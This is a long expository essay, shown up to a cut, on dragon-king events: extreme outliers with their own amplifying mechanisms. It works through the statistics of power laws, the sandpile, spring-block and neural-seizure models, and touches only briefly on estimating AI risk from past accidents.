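# Dragon-king events: extreme outliers in complex systems and what they mean for technological and AI risk

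## Power laws and the usual view of extreme events

Most earthquakes, fires, market falls and industrial accidents are small, and a few are enormous. On the usual view, the same process produces all of them, and which ones grow is a matter of chance. A long record of smaller events would then give a fair estimate of how often catastrophes will occur, but no warning of any particular one. The physicist Didier Sornette (2009) argued in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* that some of the largest events, which he named dragon-kings, have causes of their own. If he is right, that estimate can be far too low, though warning signs may precede the catastrophe. Anyone who tries to judge the worst that a young technology such as artificial intelligence could do from the minor accidents so far has to decide which view applies.

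### Heavy tails and the exponent α

Researchers rank events by size, measured by a single quantity such as energy released, money lost or people killed. The survival function, P(X > x), is the probability that an event is larger than a given size x. For some quantities it falls so fast that extremely large values never occur. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses human height as an example. The tallest adult man in the Guinness Book of Records stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of less than five. By contrast, the populations of American towns and cities in 2000 ranged from 52 people to 8 million, a ratio of at least 150,000. A distribution has a heavy tail when its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential, so that very large events are never negligible.

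The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, or Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (h/x)^α, for x of at least h.

Here h is the smallest size at which the law holds, and α, the tail exponent, sets how fast the probability falls as size increases. Doubling the size divides the probability by 2^α, whether from one to two or from a million to two million. Physicists call such a distribution scale-free, and Newman proves that only power laws have this property. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the survival function is a straight line with slope −α. A smaller α makes the line shallower and extreme events more likely.

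Many authors quote the slope of the probability density, which is α + 1, so published exponents are not all directly comparable. Newman's estimates, converted to α, include about 1.3 for the populations of American cities and about 0.8 for both solar flares and wars. Sornette lists roughly 3 for daily moves of the Dow Jones index, 2/3 for the seismic moment of earthquakes (a rough proxy for energy), 0.7 for the number of victims in thefts of personal data, and 0.3 to 0.5 for the area that wildfires burn. He gives 0.4 for wars, half of Newman's figure, from a different tabulation.

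Whether the mean and variance are finite depends on the exponent α. When α is above 1, the mean is hα/(α − 1). At 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite when α is 2 or below. Any finite list of events has a finite average, but when the mean is infinite, Newman explains, that average never settles. It stays modest through a long run of events, then jumps each time a very large one occurs, so past losses are a poor guide to future losses. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2008) describes a portfolio of derivatives exposed to British interest rates in which close to 99% of the variation over twenty years came from the single day when the European Monetary System collapsed.

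### How large the record event should be

Suppose a catalogue holds n events. About one of them should exceed the size whose survival probability is 1/n. Setting (h/x)^α equal to 1/n and solving for x gives

x = h · n^(1/α),

so the largest event grows roughly as n^(1/α). With α = 1, ten times as many events means a record ten times as large. With α = 0.5 it means a record a hundred times as large. Under an exponential distribution the largest event grows only with the logarithm of n, and going from a thousand events to a million merely doubles it. Under a heavy tail, then, new records can beat old ones by wide margins just because the list has got longer.

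The next thing to work out is how far the largest event should stand above the second largest. Call the size of the second largest y. The only constraint on the largest is that it exceeds y; otherwise it is an ordinary draw from the same law. The chance that it exceeds y by a factor of r or more is therefore

P(X > ry) / P(X > y) = (h/ry)^α / (h/y)^α = r^(−α).

Both h and y cancel, and n does not appear, so the gap between the largest and second-largest events depends only on α. Collecting more events does not narrow it. The largest event is more than ten times the second largest in 10% of catalogues when α = 1, and in about 25% when α = 0.6.

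| α | Mean | Variance | Typical largest of 1,000 events | Chance that the largest is over ten times the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5h | finite | 10h | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2h | infinite | 32h | 1% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1,000h | 10% |
| 0.6 | infinite | infinite | 100,000h | 25% |

Newman's data on 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 make a good exercise. He measures a war by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought it. The worst on that measure is the war between Paraguay and Bolivia of 1932–1935, at 382.4, against 141.5 for the First World War. That is a gap of 2.7, which looks dramatic. But with α = 0.8, a pure power law produces a gap at least that wide 45% of the time, and with Sornette's 0.4 it does so 67% of the time. (The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of event size. By raw numbers of dead, the world wars come out far ahead.)

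So a huge record event is not strange in itself. Someone who examined ten unrelated catalogues of disasters, each with α = 1, would have about a 65% chance of finding a tenfold gap in at least one of them, and might well publish the finding. A lone point at the end of a graph is weak evidence for a separate mechanism, so researchers have developed formal tests.

All of this assumes that α is known and that the power law is true, and Newman gives reasons to worry about both. He generated a million random numbers from a power law with α = 1.5, fitted a straight line to their histogram on logarithmic axes, which is a common method, and got 1.26. A better estimator exists, but its standard error is still about α/√n for n events. With thirty events and a true α of 1, the standard error is nearly 0.2, and an error of that size could put the estimated chance of a tenfold gap anywhere from 6% to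 16%. Some long-tailed distributions are also not power laws. Counts of North American birds by species span more than five orders of magnitude, but Newman thinks they probably follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

### The sandpile

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed an explanation for why so many unrelated things follow power laws. They called it self-organized criticality and illustrated it with a toy model of a sandpile.

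The model is a square grid. A grain of sand drops on a random cell. A cell that holds four grains topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours, and any neighbour that now holds four topples in turn. Grains that go over the edge leave the model. The avalanche ends when no cell holds four grains, and the next grain drops only after that. The number of topplings can serve as the event size.

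At first the grid is nearly empty and avalanches are small. Sand builds up until the average height levels off at about 2.1 grains per cell (*Story of the Developments in Statistical Physics of Fracture, Breakdown & Earthquake*, 2017). From then on, the frequency of avalanches falls with their size as a power law with a density exponent of about 1.3, or an α of about 0.3. The pile reaches this state without any tuning. Creutz explains in *Self-organized criticality* that if the pile is too steep, a large avalanche becomes likely and flattens the slope, and if it is too shallow, sand accumulates and steepens it.

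Large avalanches are unavoidable in the model because toppling moves sand without destroying any. Sand can leave only at the edge, so grains that land in the middle of a big grid must travel all the way out. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) notes that the criticality breaks down if sand has even a small chance of vanishing inside the pile.

Bak concluded from the model that a large avalanche is a small one that kept running into cells with three grains. The grain that starts an avalanche across the whole grid is no different from a grain that moves nothing, and every cell topples by the same rule. In *Complexity, contingency, and criticality*, Bak and Paczuski (1995) extended the idea to geology, biology and economics. Bak and Chen (1995) argued from the Gutenberg–Richter law, the power law of earthquake sizes, that small and large earthquakes must have essentially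 the same mechanism, since otherwise their relative frequencies would have no reason to obey one simple law. In Sornette's paraphrase of this view, a great earthquake is one that started small and did not stop. It follows that no precursor, meaning a measurable change recognisable beforehand, sets the great earthquake apart.

In the computer model, avalanches are unpredictable only in practice. Anyone who knew the height of every cell and where the next grain would land could work out the whole avalanche in advance. Seismologists don't have such detailed knowledge of the stresses in the Earth's crust.

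Bak and Chen's inference is still open to doubt. Newman reports the conventional wisdom that many mechanisms produce power laws, so a straight line on a graph does not show that the sandpile's mechanism is responsible. The line is also evidence only about the sizes observed, and Sornette disputes that the largest events lie on it. Real sand gives only partial support. *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality* describes an experiment in which small piles showed the expected scaling but large piles did not show it very well.

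### Taleb's black swan and Sornette's

Taleb defines "black swan" more narrowly than the many people who now use it for any rare catastrophe. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), he gives three criteria: the event lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. This definition depends largely on what people expect and believe, and it includes no probability distribution. Taleb says that a black swan is not an objective phenomenon. The attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

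By this standard, an ordinary draw from a known power law hardly qualifies as a black swan. The book's glossary calls events that people can partly take into account but not calculate precisely "Mandelbrotian Gray Swans", after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. Its examples include earthquakes and stock market crashes. Taleb is not entirely consistent, since the prologue counts the 1987 crash as a black swan. Perhaps he would say that it was one for traders whose models excluded it.

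Sornette uses "black swan" differently from Taleb. He treats Taleb's theory and Bak's as two statements of the standard view, in which a black swan is an extreme draw from the same power law as the smaller events, and is unpredictable because nothing distinguishes it from them. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, make the same connection and call this view dangerous because nobody can be responsible for a pure surprise. A dragon-king cannot be a black swan in Sornette's sense, but it could easily be one in Taleb's, since a catastrophe with a distinct mechanism that nobody had recognised would be a black swan to everyone it hit.

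### Extreme value theory and the end of the line

Engineers who build sea walls need to estimate the worst wave to expect in fifty years, and extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that provides such estimates. Leonard Tippett, one of its founders, worked in the cotton industry, where a thread's strength depends on its weakest fibre. The theory's central result describes maxima, much as the central limit theorem describes averages. It applies to the largest values in long blocks of independent draws from one distribution, such as the highest flood of each year. If these maxima, suitably rescaled, approach a limiting distribution as the blocks get longer, that distribution has one of three forms: one with a hard upper limit, one with a thin tail that falls roughly exponentially, or one with a power-law tail. A companion theorem describes the amounts by which events exceed a high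 threshold. Engineers fit the appropriate form to a few decades of records and extrapolate to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood.

The extrapolation assumes that every event comes from the same distribution. If a separate mechanism acts only in the very largest events, a distribution fitted to smaller events will miss it. Taleb objects more generally that many distributions can match the same data and diverge beyond them, and that the rarer the event, the more data it takes to choose between them. He estimates that it takes at least 15,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of an event that happens once in 5,000 days.

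A power law cannot continue indefinitely, because physical limits cap the size of events. A fire can burn only the forest that exists, and a war can kill only the people who are alive. For earthquakes, the limit comes from energy. With α at 2/3 the mean is infinite, so the average earthquake would release an infinite amount of energy, but the motion of the tectonic plates supplies only a finite amount. The distribution must therefore fall below the power law at some magnitude. The energy argument does not establish which magnitude, and Bak and Chen saw no reason why the distribution should not extend past magnitude 7 to 8, 9 and 10, given a geological span of time to observe it. Newman thinks that the sizes of American wildfires could follow a power law with an exponential cutoff.

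Statisticians often describe such a tail with a tapered power law,

P(X > x) = (h/x)^α · e^(−(x − h)/c),

where c is the size at which the bend sets in. Far below c the taper is invisible. Near c and above it, the exponential factor takes over and very large events all but disappear. The taper also changes what counts as a surprising gap. With α = 0.6, a pure power law gives a tenfold gap between the two largest events a 25% chance. If the second-largest event is a tenth of c, the taper cuts that chance to 10%, and if the second-largest event has already reached c, to about 3 in 100,000. Physical limits thus lead one to expect the largest events to fall below the straight line, and an event far above it is all the harder to explain as one more draw from the same law.

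## What makes an event a dragon-king

The idea began with cities and countries. Laherrère and Sornette, in *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy* (1998), fitted ten sets of data, from the sizes of oil fields to the citations of physicists, with a distribution whose survival function is

P(X > x) = exp[−(x/x₀)^c], with c between 0 and 1.

This stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but, far enough out, faster than any power law. On a graph where such a distribution forms a straight line, French cities lay close to the line, except Paris, which was far above it. Laherrère and Sornette took the name "king effect" from an earlier paper. It alludes to a new king who kills the barons to avoid competition and becomes far richer than any commoner. They found two more kings, China and India, among the populations of countries. Their fitted curve predicts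 some 370 million people for the largest of about 200 countries, but China and India each had more than 900 million. They gave no mechanism for this.

Whether an event counts as a dragon-king depends on the null model, the distribution that researchers assume for all events until a test rejects it. An event far larger than a stretched exponential predicts can be unremarkable under a power law.

Also in 1998, Johansen and Sornette reported that the largest drawdowns in financial markets (total falls from a local peak to the next local low) did not fit the distribution of the others. They called these drawdowns outliers. Sornette cites an engineering handbook that defines an outlier as an observation that "lies an abnormal distance from other values in a random sample". Statisticians usually suspect that an outlier is an error and discard it, or choose methods that hardly respond to it. Sornette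 thought that these events were the most informative ones in the record. He and Ouillon say that they have abandoned the word "outlier" because it invited people to discard such events.

Sornette's *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) again calls the events "kings". The word "dragon" was added in 2009 to stress that they differ in kind from other events. "King" refers to size, because in some countries the royal fortune is many times larger than the Pareto law of the subjects' wealth predicts. Sornette and Ouillon suggest that particular political histories produced these fortunes. If so, the royal fortunes are also somewhat different in kind, as "dragon" implies.

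### Two conditions

A dragon-king must depart from the distribution of smaller events and must result from an amplifying mechanism that is not fully active in those events, though it may be weakly present in them.

It is not always clear whether the mechanism belongs to the definition. Sornette and Ouillon define dragon-kings as different from other events in both a quantitative and a mechanistic sense, but they then present the amplifying mechanism as a hypothesis about where dragon-kings come from. If it is part of the definition, nobody can call an event a dragon-king until someone has found the mechanism. If it is a hypothesis, any sufficiently strong statistical departure will do, and the mechanism is a matter for later research. In practice they accept Paris on the result of a statistical test and hurricanes largely on physical grounds. Taking the two conditions separately gives four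 cases:

| | Known amplifying mechanism of its own | No known mechanism of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from the distribution of smaller events | The final break of a material under load | The populations of China and India |
| Does not visibly depart | Hurricanes among clusters of rain | A sandpile avalanche that crosses the whole grid |

The clearest example of a dragon-king is the final break of a composite material under constant stress. Before the break, tiny cracks open inside the material, and sensors can record the sounds they emit. The energies of these sounds follow a power law. Then one crack keeps growing and breaks the sample into pieces, releasing many times more energy than the largest crack before it. Existing damage makes further damage easier, and in the last crack this feedback continues until the sample breaks.

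China and India satisfy only the statistical condition, and "outlier" seems an adequate word for them. Their size could have a distinct cause that nobody has identified, or the fitted curve could be the wrong one for countries. A plausible story about the cause does not help much in deciding between these possibilities. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* describes a claim that the power law of Californian earthquakes breaks at magnitude 6.4 because the Earth's crust has a finite thickness. The explanation was physically reasonable, but later work found that the break was a chance fluctuation of the kind expected under a power law.

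The avalanche across the sandpile meets neither condition, and Sornette would call it a black swan. The hurricanes are hard to classify because they have a mechanism but no visible bump in the statistics.

### Errors, shocks and short tails

A measurement error can look like a dragon-king on a graph, but checking the original record usually settles whether the event was real. Instruments also often miss or understate real extremes. Peters, Christensen and Neelin (2012), in *Rainfall and Dragon-Kings*, looked for continuous weather-station measurements during a hurricane and found only one series, from Barbados. Hurricane Tomas struck the site in October 2010, cut off the island's electricity and interrupted the series. In satellite data from Hurricane Katrina, some of the highest water vapour readings appear to have reached the limit of what the algorithm could report. A catalogue may therefore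 lack dragon-kings because the instruments failed to record them.

An unusual cause is not enough to make an event a dragon-king either. Sornette and Ouillon describe an analysis by Janczura and Weron of insurance losses from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The three largest losses came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center. Despite their very different causes, all three losses fit the tail of one power law when Janczura and Weron fitted it to only the larger claims. When they fitted a power law to all the claims, the two largest stood out. Whether a loss counted as an outlier therefore depended on the claims they used to fit the null model, not on its cause.

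A large outside shock, such as the attack on the World Trade Center, can also cause a large loss without any amplifying mechanism. Sornette has in mind events that a system produces largely by itself, but most systems are constantly subject to outside shocks, and *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* raises the question of how anyone could be fully certain that a given extreme originated internally. Some events will have both internal and external causes.

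Neither condition depends on whether the event surprised people, which is what makes an event a black swan in Taleb's sense. A wide gap between the largest event and the second largest is also irrelevant unless the gap is improbable under the null model.

Tails can also fall below the power law. Peters and colleagues measured the depth of water that falls at one place during an uninterrupted spell of rain. The distribution follows a power law over about three orders of magnitude and then drops more steeply, which they attribute to the finite amount of water the atmosphere can hold. The areas of rain clusters show a similar pattern. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) reanalysed satellite data on them and found that a power law without an upper cutoff fits poorly. These shortfalls are better thought of as tapered tails than as "negative" dragon-kings. A physical cause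 does make the largest events depart from the power law, but it limits the events instead of amplifying them, so catastrophes are rarer than the power law predicts.

### Dragon-kings without a bump

Sornette holds that dragon-kings do not always show up as a break or bump in the distribution of event sizes. His example is a shell model of turbulence, which reduces a turbulent fluid to a short list of complex numbers. Each number represents the velocity of motions in one shell, and the motions in each shell are half the size of those in the shell before. Energy enters at the largest scales and passes from shell to shell until viscosity dissipates it at the smallest.

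L'vov, Pomyalov and Procaccia, in *Outliers, Extreme Events and Multiscaling* (2001), simulated a model with 28 shells. In a run of ten million steps, the velocity in the eleventh shell mostly fluctuated mildly but occasionally shot up to six or eight times its average. Small and medium values of the squared velocity closely followed an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, so short a run should have produced no values above about four times the mean, so the pulses looked like clear outliers.

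The team then rescaled the five largest pulses in the twentieth shell to the same height and width. All five had the same shape, and their duration was inversely proportional to their height. The team also followed one large pulse from the fifteenth shell to the twentieth. From one shell to the next, its height fell by a factor of about 1.2 and its duration by a factor of about 1.7, and both factors stayed roughly constant. Ordinary fluctuations scale differently. When the researchers put the distributions from several shells on a common scale, the middle parts nearly coincided but the tails did not.

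L'vov and colleagues used these regularities to predict the tail in the eleventh shell from the tail in the eighteenth, where events are so brief that even a short run contains many of them. A run a hundred times longer agreed with the prediction very well. It also filled the gaps between the isolated points of the short run, leaving a broad continuous tail where the outliers had been.

Both sides can cite this result. The paper describes the pulses as outliers in the sense that they have their own scaling properties, but it also says that events which look anomalous in a short record are a consistent part of the statistics of a long one. The same equations govern the pulses and the background, so "a different mechanism" can only mean that the same dynamics become organised differently, with a compact pulse travelling through the shells where there is normally incoherent noise. That seems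 an acceptable meaning, and nothing comparable happens in the sandpile. The evidence comes from a model, however, and *Extreme statistics and extreme events in dynamical models of turbulence* (2024) cautions that shell models cannot be expected to reproduce the statistics of real turbulence in full quantitative detail.

An ordinary shower uses up energy already stored in the atmosphere, whereas a hurricane draws energy from warm seawater, and its strong winds increase the rate at which it does so. Its closed vortex can sustain this process for days or weeks, while ordinary clusters of cloud soon break up. Peters and colleagues argued from this physics that hurricanes might be dragon-kings, and then checked the rainfall data.

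They measured an event's size as the total rate at which a connected area of rain sheds water at one moment. In the western Pacific, this rate follows a power law with α = 0.87 over about three orders of magnitude. Above about 100,000 cubic metres per second, clusters are rarer than the law predicts. The team identified hurricanes by their roughly circular shape and their persistence over several days. They avoided a wind-speed threshold because it would have built strength into the definition. Seven of the ten most powerful clusters in the western Pacific were hurricanes or hurricane-like, though one hurricane was counted twice because the satellite passed over it twice. Among the 400 most powerful, 87 were hurricanes. The pattern was weaker elsewhere, with two of the top ten in the Indian Ocean, one in the Atlantic and none in the eastern Pacific. The team used an automated search of typhoon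 tracks to extend the analysis to the 10,000 largest western Pacific clusters and found that the share of hurricanes rose with size.

Hurricanes dominate the largest rain events, but the tail of the rain distribution never rises above the power law. Sornette and Ouillon concede that rain has no dragon-kings under a naive definition, which requires events to lie above the power law. They still count hurricanes as dragon-kings because hurricanes have their own physics and make the largest events much more probable than ordinary rain alone would.

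This risks making the concept too easy to satisfy. Sornette says that no single method diagnoses dragon-kings and that researchers need several tools. If one measure of event size shows no departure, they can try another, such as financial drawdowns instead of daily price changes, or compare several scales, as in the turbulence study. Each choice may have a good reason, but someone who tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Large events also nearly always differ physically from small ones in some respect, so a critic could fairly ask whether any large event would fail to qualify.

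To keep the concept useful, it is probably best to compare candidates with the size distribution of ordinary events, including its taper, rather than with a straight power-law line. Hurricanes then qualify because clusters without a hurricane become rare faster as size increases. The turbulent pulses qualify because their scaling differs measurably from that of the background. A special mechanism would not be enough if it had no measurable effect on how often large events occur or how they scale.

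Even so, dragon-kings are alarming partly because the usual estimate of how often the largest events occur may be too low, and a dragon-king without a bump gives no reason to fear that. Extrapolating the power law of rain clusters would overestimate the frequency of the largest ones, even with hurricanes included. There may still be some chance of a warning, since a hurricane's vortex is visible before the worst of the rain.

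### A worked example

The other kind of case, in which the estimate is far too low, is easy to build. Suppose that 999 events in every 1,000 follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum size of 1. The remaining one spreads through the whole system and has a size of 10,000. For any size x from 1 up to just below 10,000, the survival function is

P(X > x) = 0.999 · x^(−1.5) + 0.001.

| | Ordinary events only | With system-wide events |
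|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 10 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| Chance of 10,000 or more | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Mean size | 3 | 13 |

The second mechanism hardly changes the probability of events of size 10, but it raises the probability more than thirtyfold at size 1,000 and a thousandfold at 10,000. It also accounts for about three quarters of the damage in the long run, since it adds 10 to a mean that would otherwise be 3.

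Suppose an analyst has a record of 1,000 events. The chance that it contains no system-wide event is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. In that case the analyst sees a clean power law, the largest event is typically about 100, and the estimate of α has a standard error of only about 0.05. If the estimate is exactly 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of exceeding 1,000 runs from roughly 0.00002 to 0.00006. The true value is about 0.001. The interval is calculated correctly, but it covers only the uncertainty about α, and the danger comes from system-wide events, which are missing from the record. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the analyst would need about 3,000 events.

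If the record contains one such event, it is easy to detect. If the second-largest event has a size of 100, the chance of a gap at least that wide under the pure power law is 100^(−1.5), or one in a thousand.

### One heavy tail or two populations

The example took the two populations for granted. With real data, a sceptic can reply that any tail heavier than expected can be redescribed as a mixture. Let f be the probability density that fits the small events and g the density of all the events. Choose a small fraction p and define

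q = [g − (1 − p)·f] / p.

As long as q is nowhere negative, it is a valid probability density, and the data can be described as a mixture of ordinary events from f and special events from q. When g has a heavier tail than f, some value of p usually meets this condition. The decomposition is only arithmetic, so fitting the data with two populations does not show that two populations exist.

Even a smooth power-law tail can be written as a mixture. Suppose each event's size comes from an exponential distribution with its own rate, and these rates follow a gamma distribution with shape α and mean α/h. The survival function of the mixture is then (1 + x/h)^(−α), which becomes a power law with exponent α when x is large. The same set of sizes could therefore come from a single heavy-tailed population or a blend of infinitely many thin-tailed ones, and we can't tell which from the sizes alone.

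In December 1999, a storm in Venezuela brought 120, 410 and 290 millimetres of rain to Maiquetía airport on three successive days. The wettest day there since 1961 had brought 140. Süveges and Davison (2012), in *A case study of a "Dragon-King"*, found that standard models of extremes could not account for the storm, partly because they handle clusters of rare events badly. A mixture of several types of rainfall cluster, varying with the season, gave a reasonable explanation. According to Sornette and Ouillon, one type consists of long wet spells with a heavy tail, and two consist of single days of rain with an upper limit. They count the storm, which belongs to the first type, as a genuine dragon-king.

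A sceptic would say that the storm was a rare but ordinary member of a heavy-tailed class, and that only the earlier model was wrong. The proposed physical explanation, persistent winds blowing from a warm sea against the coastal mountains, is plausible, but it interprets classes that the statistical model had already found. The hurricane study instead started from a known mechanism and sorted the clusters by shape and persistence.

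That difference points to the best available answer to the mixture objection, which is to identify the mechanism independently of event size. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* applies much the same standard to power laws. Reproducing a power law is very weak evidence for a model, so its supporters should derive other predictions from it and test those. Similarly, researchers should be able to use a proposed dragon-king mechanism to identify which events belong to the special population, or to predict where or when they will occur, without knowing their sizes.

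Few proposed cases meet this standard cleanly. Sornette and Ouillon describe a study by Golosovsky and Solomon of 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. Papers with more than about 1,500 citations were more common than a power law predicts. Their citation growth also had a strong steady component, while the growth of other papers was mostly random. This pattern is additional evidence, because two papers could reach the same total in different ways. But it is not fully independent of size, since a paper can hardly collect 1,500 citations without unusual growth.

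Some seismologists believe that large faults produce "characteristic" earthquakes more often than the power law for smaller earthquakes predicts. Others reply that the excess appears only because researchers count earthquakes within a boundary drawn around one fault, and that it vanishes when they count the whole region. To settle this, Sornette proposed using physical models to pick the regions where the excess should occur, without reference to their earthquake records, and then checking the records, though nobody had done this when he wrote.

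## How a system can produce dragon-kings

The physical models that Sornette had in mind treat the Earth's crust as many faults that load slowly and slip suddenly. A fault can stay locked for centuries while plate motion strains it, then release the strain in seconds. Neurons also charge up and fire. Physicists call such parts threshold oscillators. Sornette's main proposal is that the collective behaviour of many such parts depends largely on coupling (how strongly the state of one part changes the state of the others) and heterogeneity (how much the parts differ). Sornette and Osorio (2010) apply this to the brain in *Prediction*. Coupling there depends on the number and type of synapses and on signal delays between neurons. Heterogeneity can lie in the neurons' natural rhythms, the strengths of their connections or the surrounding tissue.

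### Blocks joined by springs

In 1967 Burridge and Knopoff introduced a mechanical model of a fault that illustrates both quantities. A row of blocks rests on a rough surface. Springs join each block to its neighbours and to a plate that moves forward very slowly. *A damage model based on failure threshold weakening* (2010) gives the usual rules. The plate advances until the stress on one block reaches its failure threshold. That block slips until its stress falls to a residual value, and the connecting springs pass part of the lost stress to its neighbours, which may then slip as well. The event size is the number of blocks that slip.

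The stiffness of the springs sets the coupling. Let K be the stiffness of the connecting springs and L the stiffness of the springs to the plate. When a block slips a distance d, its own stress falls by (2K + L)d and the stress on each neighbour rises by Kd. Each neighbour therefore receives a share

K / (2K + L)

of the lost stress. If all the springs are equally stiff, the share is a third. If the connecting springs are ten times weaker than the others, it is about 8%.

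Suppose that every block starts with zero stress and falls back to zero when it slips, and that the thresholds vary between 10 and 13. With equally stiff springs, the weakest block slips when the stress reaches 10. Its neighbours, also at 10, each receive another 3.3, which raises them to 13.3, above every threshold in the row. They lose more stress than the first block did, so they pass on more, and the slip runs to both ends. With the weaker connecting springs, the neighbours reach only 10.8, and the slip will usually stop within a block or two. Spreading the thresholds between 10 and 20 has much the same effect as weakening the springs, because many neighbours can then withstand the extra 3.3. This is why Sornette's diagram plots coupling against heterogeneity. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of the two as a rough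 guide.

| Coupling relative to heterogeneity | What the blocks do | Event sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Slip almost independently | Nearly all small |
| Intermediate | Slip in cascades that stop at stronger or less stressed blocks | Power law |
| High | Slip in cascades, with occasional bursts across the whole row | Power law plus dragon-kings |
| Very high | Slip together at regular intervals | Nearly all system-wide |

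The second row of the table is the regime of self-organized criticality. Slips that stop partway leave the stresses uneven, and how far the next slip travels depends on the blocks it meets. In the last row, the blocks synchronize, reaching their thresholds, slipping and starting to load again together. Li and colleagues place dragon-kings between these two regimes and describe them as failed attempts at global synchronization. Sornette's original diagram puts them in the synchronized regime. The newer placement fits Sornette's definition better, since a fully synchronized system has hardly any smaller events for a large one to stand out from.

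Simulations support the general pattern. In work by Sachs and colleagues, described by Sornette and Ouillon, stiffer springs produced larger events, and above a certain stiffness whole-system slips stood clearly above the power law. Row length also matters. *Critical behavior of slider-block model* (2009) found that at a stiffness of 1,000, rows of 25, 50 and 100 blocks gave roughly a power law plus a separate peak of whole-row events. The same stiffness was too low for rows of 500 and 1,000 blocks, where a broad peak of events about half the length of the row distorted the power law. The paper warns against interpreting the first whole-row events in a finite model as a critical point of an infinite one.

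*Slip-Size Distribution and Self-Organized Criticality in Block-Spring Models with Quenched Randomness* (2017) varied the other quantity by making the blocks differ at random. Small slips then followed a power law, which they had not done in an earlier model with identical blocks. Very large slips still deviated from the power law unless friction increased with speed. The outcome therefore also depends on the friction law, which is on neither axis of the diagram. Large events can also recur regularly without involving the whole system. In one run of the model in *A damage model based on failure threshold weakening*, the largest events came at fairly regular intervals but involved only about 25,000 of the 262,144 blocks.

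The diagram is qualitative, and Sornette and Osorio say its boundaries depend on the system. The meaning of coupling also changes from model to model. Gil and Sornette studied a continuous version of the sandpile in which sand at each place is either at rest or rolling. A steep slope sets the sand rolling, and rolling sand flattens the slope. When the slope evens out faster than rolling sets in, avalanches follow a power law. When rolling sets in faster and there is little random noise, runaway avalanches about the size of the whole system also appear. Sornette and Osorio treat the ratio of these two speeds as coupling, reasoning that larger local swings disturb neighbouring places more. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a ratio of speeds is a different quantity from the stiffness of a spring.

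### An experiment on rats

A drug can change how strongly neurons excite one another, so researchers can manipulate coupling in a brain, which they cannot do with geological faults. In *Epileptic Seizures*, Osorio, Frei and colleagues (2007) first compared 16,032 seizures, recorded directly from the brains of 60 people with epilepsy, with about 82,000 Californian earthquakes. They defined a seizure's energy as its peak intensity multiplied by its duration. Seizure energies and the seismic moments of earthquakes both followed a power law with α of about 2/3. The researchers did not consider this match sufficient, so they used the diagram to predict that increasing the coupling in a brain enough should produce seizures of a characteristic size and timing.

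Researchers gave 19 rats the convulsant 3-MPA at the highest dose the animals could survive. The seizure energies followed a power law over about two orders of magnitude and then formed a "shoulder", an excess of large seizures. The distribution of intervals between the starts of seizures also peaked at around 13 seconds, a sign of nearly periodic behaviour. Sornette reports that seizure energies followed a power law in a second group of 9 rats, which received a relatively low dose intended to raise coupling only moderately. These results match the diagram, and they are better evidence than a resemblance between two sets of records because the researchers changed the system themselves.

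Still, the researchers controlled the dose of convulsant, which is only a proxy for coupling. A convulsant could also make each neuron fire more easily, or weaken the inhibition that normally stops activity from spreading. In de Arcangelis's simulations of neurons, summarised by Sornette and Ouillon, unusually large avalanches appeared when inhibition was weak, but also when the neurons had very many connections. The rat experiments therefore support the claim that a more excitable brain can produce a second population of seizures, but they do not establish that stronger coupling was the reason.

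The experiment also did not vary heterogeneity, so it tested only one axis of the diagram. With only two doses, it could not locate the boundary between the regimes or show whether the change is sudden. The high dose caused very frequent seizures, so the low-dose group presumably supplied a smaller sample, in which a rare second population would be easy to miss. Comparing the rats with the human patients does not help much, because the researchers used different detection thresholds for the two species.

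Plenz's work on cortical networks, which Sornette and Ouillon also describe, changed the balance between excitation and inhibition in both directions. Slightly reducing excitation turned the power law of avalanche sizes into an exponential distribution. Slightly reducing inhibition produced two separate groups of avalanches, one of which contained very large events. This makes it more likely that a real shift of regime occurred in the rats, though here too the experiment altered the excitation-inhibition balance, which is related to coupling but not identical to it.

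### Weak nodes, strong nodes and system-wide failure

A power grid has no obvious counterpart to the stiffness of a spring, but engineers do reinforce the parts that fail. Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings*, built a network model around this practice. Each node has links to three others, chosen at random, and is either weak or strong. All nodes start weak, and the model then repeats these steps:

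1. Pick a node at random. If it is strong, make it weak, to represent ageing, and begin again with another node. If it is weak, it fails.
2. Let the failure spread until no more nodes fail. A weak node fails as soon as one of its neighbours has failed.
3. Repair all the failed nodes.
4. Turn each weak node that failed into a strong one with a small probability ε, then return to the first step.

In the "inoculation" version of the model, strong nodes never fail, while in the otherwise identical "complex contagion" version, a strong node fails once two of its neighbours have failed. Both versions settle into a steady state without tuning. When weak nodes are plentiful, failures are large and create many strong nodes. When weak nodes are scarce, failures are small and ageing gradually weakens the network.

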